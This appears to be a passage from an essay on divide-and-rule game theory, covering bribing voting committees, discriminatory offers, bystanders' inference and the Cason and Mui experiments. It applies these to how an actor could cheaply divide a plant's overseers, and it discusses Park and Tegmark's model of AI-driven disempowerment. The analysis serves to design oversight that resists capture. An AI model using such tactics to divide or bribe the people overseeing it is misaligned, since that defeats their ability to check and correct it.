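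An actor may not need to reward anybody in advance. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) models a ruler whom the citizens can depose only by cooperating. The ruler threatens a punitive tax on anyone who proposes this, and promises the proceeds to the people whose help the proposer would need. At the chemical plant, the company could let the three overseers know that the first to suggest a joint complaint will lose its contract and the other two will share the work. If all three believe the threat, none will suggest it, and anyone who later searches the company's records will find no payments or reprisals.

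### A bribe that costs almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a group that decides by vote can be much cheaper to corrupt than one person, even though the actor has more people to bribe. Its example is a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell a shared green space on terrible terms, but the method works just as well on overseers.

Suppose three overseers vote on whether to clear the actor, and clearing it takes two votes. Each overseer loses 4 points if the committee clears it. The actor promises 5 points to any overseer whose vote to clear is decisive, which happens when exactly one of the others also votes to clear. It promises 0.1 points to anyone else who votes to clear. One overseer's payoffs are as follows.

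| One overseer's vote | Neither of the others clears | One of the others clears | Both of the others clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against clearing | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| To clear | 0.1 | 1 | −3.9 |

In every column, an overseer does better by voting to clear. If its vote isn't decisive, it gains 0.1 points. If its vote is decisive, it receives 5 points and loses 4. All three therefore vote to clear, so no single vote is decisive. The actor gives them 0.3 points in total, and they lose 12 between them.

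A single official with the same preferences would have demanded more than 4 points. The committee also approves worse bargains than the official would. If being cleared were worth only 1 point to the actor, the actor would lose by bribing the official but still gain by bribing the committee.

This offer turns the vote into a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the overseers all promise to vote against, each does better by breaking the promise, so talking cannot solve the problem, and neither can assurance, the natural remedy for a stag hunt.

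The trick works under any voting rule except one that requires every overseer to agree before the actor can proceed. Under that rule, the alarm threshold is one, so every vote to clear is decisive if the actor succeeds. The actor must then compensate all three overseers in full and pay more than 12 points in total. If instead all three must object to stop the actor, it can promise 5 points to anyone who is alone in voting to clear and again pay only 0.3. A low threshold therefore protects against this kind of bribery, but it also lets one mistaken or greedy overseer block everything.

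The actor must be able to see how each overseer voted, and the overseers must believe that it would pay the 10 points it would owe them if exactly two voted to clear. Dal Bó suggests that a large corporation that deals with one committee after another might keep such promises to protect its reputation. He also assumes that overseers care only about the result and the money, and that they can't make binding contracts with each other.

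Real bribery is usually cruder, but it can exploit the same weakness. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's attempts to bribe a jury. Judging from the testimony of a witness named Partin, Hoffa appears to have been trying to convince jurors that he had already bought the panel. A juror who believes this expects to have little influence on the verdict and may accept a smaller bribe. An actor may also save money by bribing more people than it needs, because each additional bribe makes everyone's vote less likely to matter.

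### What a secret ballot changes

If the overseers vote in secret, the actor cannot tell whose vote was decisive or even who voted to clear it. It can only make promises that depend on the committee's decision, such as paying a particular overseer if the committee clears it. That overseer would then be paid for a clearance however they voted, and will still want the committee to reject the actor unless the payment exceeds 4 points. The actor has to win over two of the three overseers this way, so it has to pay just over 8 points instead of 0.3.

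A secret ballot therefore prevents the cheap bribe but not the expensive one. In a small group, the vote totals can also reveal how each member voted, as when a committee announces that it cleared the actor by three votes to none. Dal Bó notes that an actor who can see the totals can devise complicated offers that again cost it very little, although these are less reliable and depend on every voter knowing about them. Three overseers should therefore announce only the result, not the vote count.

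Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* (2024) argues that attempts to buy votes may make them doubt this. An overseer who is offered money might reasonably wonder whether the company can see how they vote, since it would otherwise have little reason to pay.

The main drawback of secrecy is that the public cannot see the votes either. Suppose overseers lose their jobs if the public knows they wrongly cleared the actor. Under a public vote, only those who voted to clear the actor are removed. Under a secret vote, Dal Bó assumes that the public sees a bad result, cannot tell who caused it and replaces the whole committee. The table applies his formulas to three overseers who each lose 4 points when the committee clears the actor, ignoring tiny payments like the 0.1.

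| Value of keeping the job | Cost of bribing a public vote | Cost of bribing a secret vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 28 | 28 |

With a public vote, the actor chooses the cheaper of two options. It can use the conditional bribe on all three overseers and compensate them only for their lost jobs, or it can compensate two of them for both their lost jobs and the direct harm of a bad decision. Once the job is worth twice as much as that harm, secrecy no longer makes bribery more expensive. Public voting then has the advantage, because the public can remove the corrupt overseers and keep the honest ones.

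Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless accountability is both strong and well informed. If an overseer answers to people who cannot judge the decision, or who would reward the wrong one, it is safer for the overseer to vote in secret. He adds that the actor may be able to offer benefits to the people the overseer answers to. For example, a government can offer public works to a legislator's district, and the voters there will forgive a vote they would otherwise have punished. Qin similarly bribed the courts that its rivals' generals answered to.

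Dal Bó also considers letting the committee defend itself. After the actor makes its offers, the overseers vote secretly on whether to require unanimity to clear it, and then vote publicly on the case. If all three must support the rule change, the actor can block the change by compensating one overseer, so the actor's cost rises to about 4. If any overseer can impose the change alone, which in effect gives each of them a veto whenever they want one, the cost rises to 12. A committee would have to weigh this protection against the good projects that a stubborn member could stop.

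### Offers that treat overseers differently

Conditional bribes offer everyone the same terms, and the voting rule divides them. More often, an actor makes discriminatory offers, giving some parties better terms than others so that they don't act together. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, Che and Spier (2008) find that when several plaintiffs would have to pay fixed legal costs to go to court, the defendant divides them and settles their claims for less than the claims are jointly worth.

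In a simple example, three plaintiffs each have a claim worth 10 points, and a trial costs 18 points in total, shared among those who sue. Each plaintiff ends up with 4 points if all three sue and 1 point if only two do. A plaintiff suing alone would lose money, and so drops the case. The defendant offers slightly more than 4 points to the first plaintiff, slightly more than 1 to the second and a token amount to the third.

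The first plaintiff accepts because it could not do better in court, even with everyone's help. The second now has at most one partner, so suing would be worth at most 1 point, and it accepts too. The third then has no case worth bringing. The defendant has paid about 5 points to settle claims that were jointly worth 12 after costs.

If the defendant had divided the same 5 points equally, the plaintiffs could still have refused together and collected 4 each in court. They might have panicked and settled, but the offer would not have forced them to. Unequal terms rule out joint refusal because they start by giving one plaintiff an offer that is better to accept no matter what the others do.

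Che and Spier find that the problem gets worse with more plaintiffs and when the defendant approaches them one after another. They also find a benefit, since more cases settle and less money goes to lawyers. But a company that can settle claims cheaply has less reason to avoid causing harm. In oversight, this drawback probably matters more than the savings, since the purpose is to make the actor behave better.

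Their remedies are transfer payments among the plaintiffs, voting rules and covenants to refuse discriminatory offers. In the example, a covenant that everyone must receive the same terms would force the defendant to offer more than 4 points each, or 12 in total, to be certain of a settlement. Sharing the proceeds through transfer payments would make the first plaintiff less tempted to leave. A binding vote on whether to settle also keeps the group together, but a public ballot may expose the plaintiffs to Dal Bó's conditional bribe. Overseers could use similar rules, such as refusing any contract with the actor that is not open to all of them on the same terms.

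### Which overseer the actor approaches first

When overseers have different amounts at stake, an actor has to decide which one to start with. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) studies this problem in a broad class of situations where a principal makes public offers to several agents, and each agent's payoff may depend on what the others do. Each payment depends only on the recipient's own choice, which rules out bribes that depend on how others vote.

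Chan finds that the principal should rank the agents by weight, which measures how strongly an agent's payoff responds to changes that matter to all of them. The principal should start with the lightest agent and make it an offer good enough that it will accept no matter what the others do. Once that agent is certain to accept, the next lightest has a reason to accept too, and so on up to the heaviest.

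When each acceptance makes the next one easier, the actor can offer less in total by starting with the overseer who needs the least compensation. Suppose it wants both the auditor and the inspector to accept its offers. Whoever accepts first needs 10 points for each unit of personal stake, and whoever accepts second needs only 4. The auditor's stake is 1 and the inspector's is 3. If the actor starts with the auditor, it must give the auditor 10 points and the inspector 12, or 22 in total. If it starts with the inspector, it must give the inspector 30 points and the auditor 4, or 34 in total, because the higher rate then applies to the larger stake.

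Inequality also makes the overseers in the valve example much easier to break up. The company needed just over 50 points to break up three equal overseers. If a successful complaint is worth only 70 to the inspector, the company can silence the inspector with a little over 10, and the others then stay silent without being offered anything.

An agent's weight in Chan's ranking is different from its power. When the agents contribute to a public good, meaning something that benefits all of them whether or not they contributed, the ranking depends on how much each agent values the good, not on how important its contribution is. In networks, the ranking depends on how much an agent values the connections relative to how important that agent is to others. The number of connections doesn't matter, which contradicts the usual advice to make the best offers to central members. If this carries over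 to oversight, the member who most needs protection may be a minor one who doesn't much care about the outcome.

Chan's ranking is best for an actor that is fairly pessimistic about how agents will behave when several outcomes are possible. A more optimistic actor might make lower offers and hope that everyone accepts. The model also assumes that everybody's payoffs are common knowledge, but a real company would have to guess how much each inspector cared.

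### Partners who expect betrayal

The powerful actor may also be a member of the group, as when ministers or generals share power and each has to watch the others. In an earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, distrust can keep such a group stable. The stronger side always wins a fight, so if two of three members join forces to remove the third, the weaker of the two knows that the stronger would then remove him. He therefore refuses to join, and all three keep their share of power.

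Polborn and Polborn change one assumption, so that the stronger side is more likely to win but not certain to. If the attackers have combined power *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*^α/(*a*^α + *d*^α). A larger α makes the stronger side more likely to win.

When three members are equally powerful and α is 2, two of them attacking the third have twice his power and an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the two winners then fight each other, each has an even chance. Each partner therefore has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which is better than the third he would keep in peace, even though betrayal is certain.

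The same calculation shows how a group of equals can destroy itself. In the model, trios rarely remain at peace. Peace requires substantial differences in power between all three members, and fights whose outcomes are neither too predictable nor too random. Near-equality, which helps people in a stag hunt, makes attacking a colleague more tempting here.

Polborn and Polborn's main example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin died in 1924. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. In 1925 and 1926 he turned on those two with help from Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out. Trotsky lost power next, and by 1930 Stalin had removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky from the leadership too. Few observers in 1924 would have named Stalin as the most powerful of these leaders, so his colleagues did not know which of them they most needed to watch.

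The model also gives some reason for hope, because a member who acts first can sometimes bring in a reluctant ally whom no negotiation could have persuaded. When the stronger side is very likely to win, the weakest member may prefer peace to any plot. But if the middle member attacks the strongest alone, the weakest may join in, because otherwise he will probably have to face the strongest by himself later. An overseer who makes a complaint public might bring in hesitant colleagues in the same way, provided that they would be worse off if the complaint failed. The colleagues in the valve example would not be worse off, because they earn 60 points for silence whatever happens to the objector.

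### When division does not pay

All these models assume that the actor benefits when the others fail to cooperate. Kenkel (2023), in *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*, questions whether this is true of rulers. In his model, groups divide their labour between producing goods, resisting the ruler and fighting each other. The ruler's income depends on the tax rate, how much of the tax the ruler can collect despite resistance, and how much there is to tax.

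Internal conflict reduces resistance, but it also takes people away from productive work. Suppose a united population produces 80 points and resists enough to hold the ruler to 40 per cent, or 32. A divided population resists less, so the ruler collects 50 per cent, but if the fighting has cut production to 60, he gets only 30. In Kenkel's model, when the ruler lives on the population's labour, the loss of production always outweighs the gain from weaker resistance.

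The result reverses if the ruler relies on income from an oil field or a similar source. If the oil brings in 80 points whatever the population does, division raises the ruler's income from 32 to 40. The appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* shows that the highest tax rate such a ruler can set without provoking any resistance rises with the number of factions.

A post on Duck of Minerva about an earlier draft of Kenkel's paper distinguishes creating divisions from exploiting them. If a population is already divided, turning the groups against each other benefits a ruler who taxes their labour. But the ruler would do even better if the population had been united from the start, and so has no reason to create new hostility.

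Not everyone agrees that resource wealth is essential. In *Beyond Divide and Rule*, De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas (2017) argue that a weak ruler can gain from letting ethnic groups fight, even though production falls, because the ruler can then put more effort into raising taxes. They report supporting data from many countries, but it may be hard to tell from such data whether a ruler let a civil war happen or was too weak to prevent it.

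In both models, income from natural resources makes division more attractive. Acemoglu and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion, but their reason is that foreign aid and resource income give a ruler the money to buy off opponents.

Most actors under oversight are closer to the ruler with the oil field. A chemical company makes its money by selling chemicals, so it loses little if its inspector and its auditor quarrel. Kenkel's argument applies when the actor needs something that the overseers produce together. For example, a company may need a safety certificate to get a loan, and the bank is less likely to believe the certificate if the overseers publicly contradict each other. Such a company has a reason not to start a quarrel among them, although it may still take advantage of an existing one.

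## Why the next target stays out of the first target's fight

Bribes and punishments explain why a beneficiary keeps quiet while the actor attacks somebody else, but a party that has faced neither may also stay out of the fight because it can't tell whether it is next. In 1938 Hitler described his claim to the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about the ethnic Germans who lived there. Other countries had little to fear if that was true, but if the claim was the first step in a larger plan, they would have done better to resist while Czechoslovakia could still fight beside them.

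*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this kind of doubt. In the model, the bystander reasons correctly and understands what joint resistance could achieve, but stays out because the first attack may have nothing to do with the bystander.

### The order of moves

The actor knows how much it would gain from subduing the first victim and from subduing the bystander. The other two know only that the actor would gain more from subduing the first victim, perhaps because it lies closer or because the actor has an old claim on its land. The game has three stages.

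1. The actor attacks the first victim or does nothing.
2. The first victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the bystander sees this and decides whether to join.
3. Unless the two have fought together, the actor can now attack the bystander, which has to surrender or fight alone.

The table defines the symbols and gives the values from the paper's main example, taking a party's loss from defeat as 1.

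| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁, *b*₂ | The actor's gain from subduing the first victim and the bystander | From 0 to 1, with *b*₂ no larger than *b*₁ |
| *c* | The actor's cost of attacking one party | Varies |
| ℓ | A party's loss if the actor subdues it | 1 |
| *d* | A party's cost of fighting | 0.4 |
| *p*₁ | The actor's chance of beating one party that fights alone | 0.8 |
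| *p*₂ | The actor's chance of beating both together | 0.2 |

A party that surrenders loses 1. A party that fights loses 0.4 whatever the result, and the actor may still win, so the party expects to lose 1.2 in total if it fights alone and 0.6 if both fight. Surrendering is therefore better than fighting alone but worse than fighting together.

Suppose everyone knows that the actor would profit from attacking both. A bystander that waits will later face the actor alone and lose 1, but if it joins the first victim, it loses only 0.6. So it joins, and the first victim fights because it expects this. The bystander has already seen whether the first victim resists, so it doesn't have to guess, as it would in a stag hunt. Knowing the actor's aims would therefore be enough to unite the two. But if the actor wanted only the first victim, this knowledge wouldn't save that victim, because the bystander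 cares only about itself.

### How likely the danger has to be

Now suppose that the bystander doesn't know the actor's aims. Let φ be the chance that the bystander is next, given that the actor has attacked the first victim. The bystander loses φℓ on average if it waits and *p*₂ℓ + *d* if it joins. It stays out when φℓ is at most *p*₂ℓ + *d*, or equivalently when φ is at most κ = *p*₂ + *d*/ℓ.

In the example, κ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so a bystander that thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of being next still does better to wait.

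To calculate φ, Che and colleagues draw two values at random between 0 and 1 and make the larger one the actor's gain from the first victim. If the first victim is going to surrender, the actor attacks it unless both values are below *c*, the cost of an attack, so the probability of an attack is 1 − *c*². The actor goes on to attack the bystander only if both values are above *c*, which has probability (1 − *c*)². Dividing the second probability by the first gives φ = (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), which is 82 per cent when *c* is 0.1, 60 per cent at 0.25, and 33 per cent at 0.5.

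The more an actor loses by attacking, the safer a bystander feels after seeing it attack someone else. When the actor would lose little, almost any target is worth attacking. An actor that attacks despite heavy losses must have badly wanted to attack the first target, and it is less likely to want to attack the second as much.

| Cost of an attack | Chance that the bystander is next | Bystander's response | Actor attacks first victim | Actor attacks bystander |
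|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | Joins | 50% | 50% |
| Just under 0.25 | Just over 60% | Joins | 0% | 0% |
| Just over 0.25 | Just under 60% | Stays out | 94% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | Stays out | 75% | 25% |

When each attack costs 0.1, half of all possible actors want the two targets enough to fight them together. Fewer do at higher costs. Even an actor that values both targets at the maximum of 1 has a one in five chance of winning 2, an expected gain of 0.4, so nobody attacks once each attack costs more than 0.2. But when the cost reaches 0.25, the bystander thinks it is in so little danger that it prefers to wait, and the first victim surrenders because it can no longer count on help. Now every actor that values the first victim at more than 0.25 attacks, which is all but one in sixteen. The bystander's own chance of being attacked rises from zero to 56 per cent.

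What an actor loses by attacking can include its reputation, so the result may apply to norms against aggression. If everyone regards aggression as unthinkable, they may assume that an aggressor had an exceptional reason. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, each described its action as settling a particular claim. Che and colleagues use such cases as illustrations and do not test the model on them. They also cite Ripsman and Levy's argument that Britain appeased Hitler largely to gain time, which would make the doubt about his aims less important.

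The jump at 0.25 depends on what the victims expect of each other. Joint resistance can still be stable above that cost. No actor in this example attacks if everyone expects the bystander to join and the bystander would treat a surprise attack as a sign of wider ambitions. Che and colleagues get the jump by assuming that the victims settle on the outcome the actor prefers whenever it is available. Under their milder assumption that the victims sometimes resist, attacks still jump to 94 per cent just above 0.25. At a cost of 0.3, attacks happen in 80 per cent of cases instead of 91, and about a fifth of them meet joint resistance. A firm understanding between the victims could therefore prevent the jump even if neither learned anything new about the actor.

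In the model, the actor also incurs the same penalty for every attack, although an actor can ruin its reputation only once. If the penalty were 0.5 for the first attack and only 0.1 for the second, the bystander's chance of being next would be about 88 per cent instead of 33. The first attack would then give the bystander a good reason to join the first target's fight.

### What shifts the bystander's guess

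In the example, the actor's two values are independent, but a bystander is in more danger if they tend to move together. At a cost of 0.5, each value has an even chance of being high enough to justify an attack. With independent values, both are high enough a quarter of the time and at least one is three quarters of the time, so the bystander's danger is one in three. If instead both are high enough 40 per cent of the time and neither is another 40 per cent, the danger is two in three, and the bystander joins the fight. An actor using salami tactics therefore benefits when each victim thinks its own quarrel is separate.

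Rhetoric can change the bystander's guess if it reveals something about the actor. Suppose the cost is again 0.5 and the bystander learns that the actor values the two targets within 0.2 of each other. Its danger rises to 80 per cent, so it joins the fight. If it learns that the gap is wider, its danger falls to 16 per cent. Actors that value the two targets similarly would face joint resistance, so attacks fall from 75 to 55 per cent of cases.

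Che and colleagues assume that the message is true, which is a strong assumption because an actor with large ambitions has the most to gain by claiming modest ones. They argue that an actor's choice of what to talk about can be informative even when the facts are well known. For example, Putin has emphasized Ukraine's special place in Russian history, while Zelenskyy has warned other Europeans that the weapons aimed at Ukraine are already aimed at them.

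A bystander may also prefer a comforting belief. If it can convince itself to halve its estimate of the danger, and values feeling safe as much as being safe, it will stay out until the real danger passes 80 per cent instead of 60. Che and colleagues distinguish this from what they call magical thinking, the belief that staying neutral will itself earn the actor's goodwill. Neutrality was a reasonable policy for the Netherlands, which had been neutral for a century and had escaped the First World War, but Germany invaded it in 1940.

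### Treaties and further allies

A non-aggression treaty can leave the party it is meant to protect worse off. Suppose attacking carries a penalty of 0.2. Without a treaty, the bystander would join the first victim's defence, so no actor would attack. Suppose instead that the actor and the bystander sign a treaty, and whichever of them breaks it loses 0.1. The bystander's estimate of its own danger drops from 67 per cent to 51, and its loss from joining rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so it stays out. The actor attacks the first victim in 96 per cent of cases and goes on to break the treaty in 49 per cent.

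Che and colleagues compare this to the 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, which Germany broke two years later. The comparison is loose, because the Soviet Union took part of Poland for itself rather than only standing by.

A defence treaty between the two potential victims works better, because it only has to penalise the bystander enough for staying out, not convince it of the danger. At an attack cost of 0.5, the bystander's danger is 33 per cent and the threshold for joining is 60 per cent, so a penalty of a little over 0.27, about a quarter of the loss from defeat, makes it join.

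Allies may not keep such promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) estimates that states fulfil about 75 per cent of their alliance commitments. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) lowers this to 50 per cent, using updated data for 1816 to 2003. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, estimates about two-thirds, using updated data and different coding rules. Nieman and Gibler report on the blog Political Violence at a Glance that allies break their commitments more often in riskier environments, which is when a threatened state most needs its allies.

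Even the lowest of these estimates would make the first victim in the example fight, since it needs only a one in three chance of help. The same chance of help would deter the actor less, because the actor could hope that the ally would stay out. The estimates also leave out any treaty that prevented a war.

A third potential victim can make the first one's position worse. In another of Che and colleagues' examples, the bystander has a 60 per cent chance of being next, and a third party may be attacked after it. Each party loses 1 if it is defeated, 0.5 if it resists as part of a pair, and 0.4 if it resists in a group of three. If the third party would not help later, the bystander expects to lose 0.6 by waiting, so it helps the first victim now. If the third party would help later, the bystander expects to lose only 0.3 by waiting, so it waits and the first victim has to surrender, even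 though all three would have resisted together if the bystander had joined.

### Disunity among people threatened by AI

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, ask why people whose livelihoods AI threatens do not resist together. They contrast current victims, such as artists who have already lost work to image generators, with future victims who still feel safe. In their model, one movement wants to restrict AI to stop it from replacing people, and another wants to prevent those restrictions. Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, which fight a series of battles. The odds in each battle depend on the strength of the parts fighting it. A movement with three parts loses the conflict once it has lost three more battles than it has won.

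Park and Tegmark's formula gives a united movement a 33 per cent chance of beating an undivided opponent twice as strong. The chance falls to 24 per cent if the movement splits in two and 17 per cent if it splits in three. Against an undivided opponent a quarter as strong, however, splitting in two raises the movement's chance from 80 to 86 per cent, because it can then survive losing the first battle. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best only if the opponent is strong enough, and they assume from then on that the movement promoting AI is.

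Members of the threatened movement then decide whether to make the sacrifice that greater unity requires, and any one of them can veto it. In the example with the stronger opponent, uniting two parts into one raises the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points, so a member should agree only if victory is worth at least 10.5 times the sacrifice. Impatient members will value a future victory less, and some will underestimate the harm they face or even expect to gain from the other side's success. Members who think defeat is certain also see little point in the sacrifice. If they believed the opponent was 20 times as strong, unity would seem to add only about 2 points, and victory would have to be worth about 44 times the sacrifice. Overconfident members also refuse, because they expect to win anyway.

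Most of these members misjudge the threat or care too little about the future, so Park and Tegmark want to alarm them sooner. An earlier alarm would not necessarily help the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, who already knows how dangerous actors are on average but needs to learn how dangerous this one is.

Park and Tegmark's model leaves out a common problem in real movements, where some members enjoy the benefits of unity but leave the work to others. It also treats unity as a number, although artists who want royalties and people who fear human extinction may want different laws. The evidence is thin, and Park and Tegmark call it preliminary. They list statements by AI executives that could encourage defeatism or complacency, but acknowledge that these don't prove intent to divide people. They also give historical cases that fit the theory. In one, the packaging industry founded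 an anti-litter campaign that drew attention away from the companies producing the waste.

Park and Tegmark's most encouraging case is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won protections against AI after 146 days. They credit the writers' decision to act early. But the writers already had a union and a contract to negotiate, and most people threatened by AI have neither.

### Overseers whom the actor discredits one at a time

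Suppose the chemical company accuses its auditor of incompetence and demands a replacement. The inspector has to judge whether the company objects to this auditor or to anyone who mentions the valves. The same kind of inference arises outside war. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform may open the way to breaches of the rule of law, and citizens who don't know its intentions but must decide whether to replace it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, similarly observes that when a government uses seemingly legal means, defenders of democracy often disagree about whether there is a threat at all.

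The inspector must also consider that the accusation may be true. Suppose it would put its chance of being the next target at 80 per cent if the company had invented the charge, but thinks there is a one in four chance that the auditor is incompetent and the company will stop after removing them. Its estimate then falls to 60 per cent. A company that wants to remove several overseers therefore has a reason to start with the one who is easiest to criticise.

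The rule for staying out carries over as well, though the numbers may be very different. Defending the auditor might do the inspector only 5 per cent of the harm that losing its own position would, and the company might defeat the two of them one time in ten. The threshold κ is then 0.15 instead of 0.6, and the inspector should speak up even if it thinks it will probably be left alone. This makes the overseers harder to divide, but they will also defend each other on a slight suspicion that they are next, even when the accused colleague deserves to be removed. An agreement to defend anyone the company accused could easily become collusion.

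Other results depend on payoffs that resemble those of a war. The first victim surrenders because fighting alone is worse, but an auditor who is about to be dismissed may have little more to lose by protesting. Joint resistance also deters the actor partly because it loses twice as much by fighting two parties as by fighting one. But a company could accuse the auditor and the inspector of conspiring against it, and a single publicity campaign might discredit both.

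The actor's motive may matter most. In Che and colleagues' model, the actor gains something separate from each victim, whereas the company wants to get rid of the check. If all three overseers must object to stop the plant, the company only has to replace the auditor with someone compliant. The inspector can correctly conclude that it won't be attacked next, and the valves still go unrepaired. If one objection is enough, the company has to silence all three, so an attack on the auditor is strong evidence that the others are next. Requiring few objections therefore gives overseers a selfish reason to defend each other. If many are required, overseers have to care about the valves to do so.

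## Laboratory experiments on resisting divide and rule

Cason and Mui paid students to play Weingast's game, in which a leader's attack fails only if players A and B both challenge it. This let them measure two things that theory cannot predict: how many beneficiaries will stand aside while the leader attacks the other player, and how much it helps if the players can talk.

Cason and Mui released the study as a working paper in 2012 and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 2014. It covers 42 sessions with 378 students in the United States and Australia, and also uses results for 144 students from an earlier experiment. *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2006) describes that experiment. In the neutrally worded instructions, the leader was "Person 1" and the other two participants chose between X and Y. Leaders kept their role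 for the whole session, which usually lasted about 50 rounds.

In some sessions the students met new partners every round. In others the same three people stayed together for eight rounds, for all 50, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In some sessions of each kind, A and B also sent each other messages saying whether they intended to challenge, after seeing what the leader had done. The messages were not binding, and the leader knew about them but could not read them.

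### How often leaders attacked

The table gives average results after round 20. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-rule attacks that both players challenged.

| How long the three stayed together | Leader attacked, no messages | Leader attacked, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
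| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| All 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone was a weak defence. Leaders still attacked in two-thirds of rounds when the same people played together all session, and their attack rate in the die-roll version did not differ significantly from the rate when players met strangers. Messages alone worked about as well as the longest repetition, and leaders attacked least when players had both.

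The leader's payoffs help to explain why attacks were so common. A leader who attacks one player gains 2 extra points if the attack works and loses 6 if both players challenge it, so attacking gains points on average as long as fewer than one in four attacks fail. Without messages, at most 14 per cent failed. Messages brought the failure rate close to the break-even point, which may be why a modest rise in resistance had a large effect on leaders. The averages also understate how willing some groups were to resist, because leaders who met joint resistance often stopped attacking, and their groups then dropped out of the count.

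In the first ten rounds, A and B jointly defeated 69 per cent of the attacks that targeted both of them, so these attacks earned the leader only about 3.7 points on average, compared with 6 for attacking nobody. The students playing leader discovered divide and rule for themselves, and after round ten 95.5 per cent of attacks targeted only one player.

Sessions varied widely around these averages. With both messages and 50 rounds, leaders attacked 10 per cent of the time in one session and 94 per cent in another. Each cell in the table is based on only six or eight sessions, and the effect of messages in the eight-round groups was only marginally significant. The effect was in the same direction in all four rows, though, and Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith later replicated the earlier finding that messages reduce attacks.

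### Why the beneficiary's promise matters most

Messages could help the players only if they conveyed information. Cason and Mui's counts for all the sessions with messages add up to 2,312 attacks that each targeted a single player.

| Who promised to challenge | Number of attacks | Both challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
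| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims promised to challenge 73 per cent of the time, but the promise alone had almost no effect. Nearly every victim wants help, so a victim's promise reveals little. A beneficiary loses points by challenging, and one who cares only about points has no reason to ask the victim to join in. A beneficiary's promise is therefore a fairly good sign that they dislike the leader's actions enough to give up points.

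The victim needs this information because its decision is close. Given the game's payoffs, a victim should challenge if there is more than a one in six chance that the beneficiary will too. Beneficiaries challenged between about 10 and 30 per cent of the time, so without a message the victim was often right to give up. The two players wrote their messages at the same time, and some victims who had announced that they would stay quiet changed their minds after reading the beneficiary's promise.

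Some of the gap between 2 and 59 per cent would have existed without messages, because people who promise to resist are more inclined to resist anyway. Comparing sessions with and without messages gives better evidence of cause and effect, and joint resistance was 8 to 17 percentage points higher in the sessions with messages. Messages also led to fewer pointless sacrifices, as the share of attacks that only one player challenged fell from 28–42 per cent to 22–29 per cent.

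Players' current promises predicted resistance better than their past behaviour did. Once Cason and Mui accounted for the current messages, resistance in the previous round predicted little unless both players had resisted. Messages also helped in the first round, when players had no past behaviour to go on. Among groups that would stay together for all 50 rounds, joint resistance to a first-round attack was 25 per cent without messages and 81 per cent with them, although there were only 18 groups of each kind.

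Even so, two players who had both promised to challenge failed to do so about four times in ten. For overseers, this means that a private channel makes a joint complaint much more likely, but they still can't safely rely on a colleague's promise.

### What happened to beneficiaries who resisted

Leaders usually turned on beneficiaries who challenged them, without anyone suggesting it. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader attacked in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary challenged the first attack, and the leader made the beneficiary the next victim in eight of them. In another 13 games, both the victim and the beneficiary challenged the first attack, and the leader made the beneficiary the next victim in 10.

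Those figures exaggerate the danger because they leave out leaders who stopped attacking. Across all the repeated games, a challenge by the beneficiary more than doubled the odds that a leader who attacked again would switch to attacking the beneficiary. It also more than doubled the odds that the leader would leave both players alone. The victim's challenge had no detectable effect on either. Cason and Mui counted 30 eight-round games in which the leader attacked at least once but then settled into leaving both players alone, and a beneficiary had challenged in 26 of them.

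Cason and Mui ran six more sessions to test whether fear of retaliation was holding people back. They allowed no messages and shuffled the labels A and B every round to hide the challenger's identity from the leader. After round 20, beneficiaries challenged 30.2 per cent of attacks, up from 12.8 per cent with fixed labels, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Hiding identities raised joint resistance more than messages did in groups that also played for eight rounds. Beneficiaries challenged often enough to make it worthwhile for victims to join them.

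Shuffling the labels also kept the leader from rewarding silence. A beneficiary who stays quiet can expect to remain a beneficiary when labels are fixed, but when they are shuffled it has an even chance of being the victim of the next attack, however loyal it has been. Since shuffling also kept the leader from punishing resistance, the experiment does not show which effect mattered more. Cason and Mui did not combine shuffled labels with messages, so it is also unclear whether the benefits of the two would add up.

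### Paying buyers to shut out a rival

Cason and Mui fixed what the leader could offer, but a second group of experiments lets the actor set its own terms. These experiments come from competition law, where the worry is that a dominant seller may pay its customers to sign exclusive contracts. Suppose there are two buyers, and a cheaper rival can afford to enter the market only if both are free to buy from it. If either buyer signs, the rival stays out, which economists call exclusion, and both buyers keep paying high prices.

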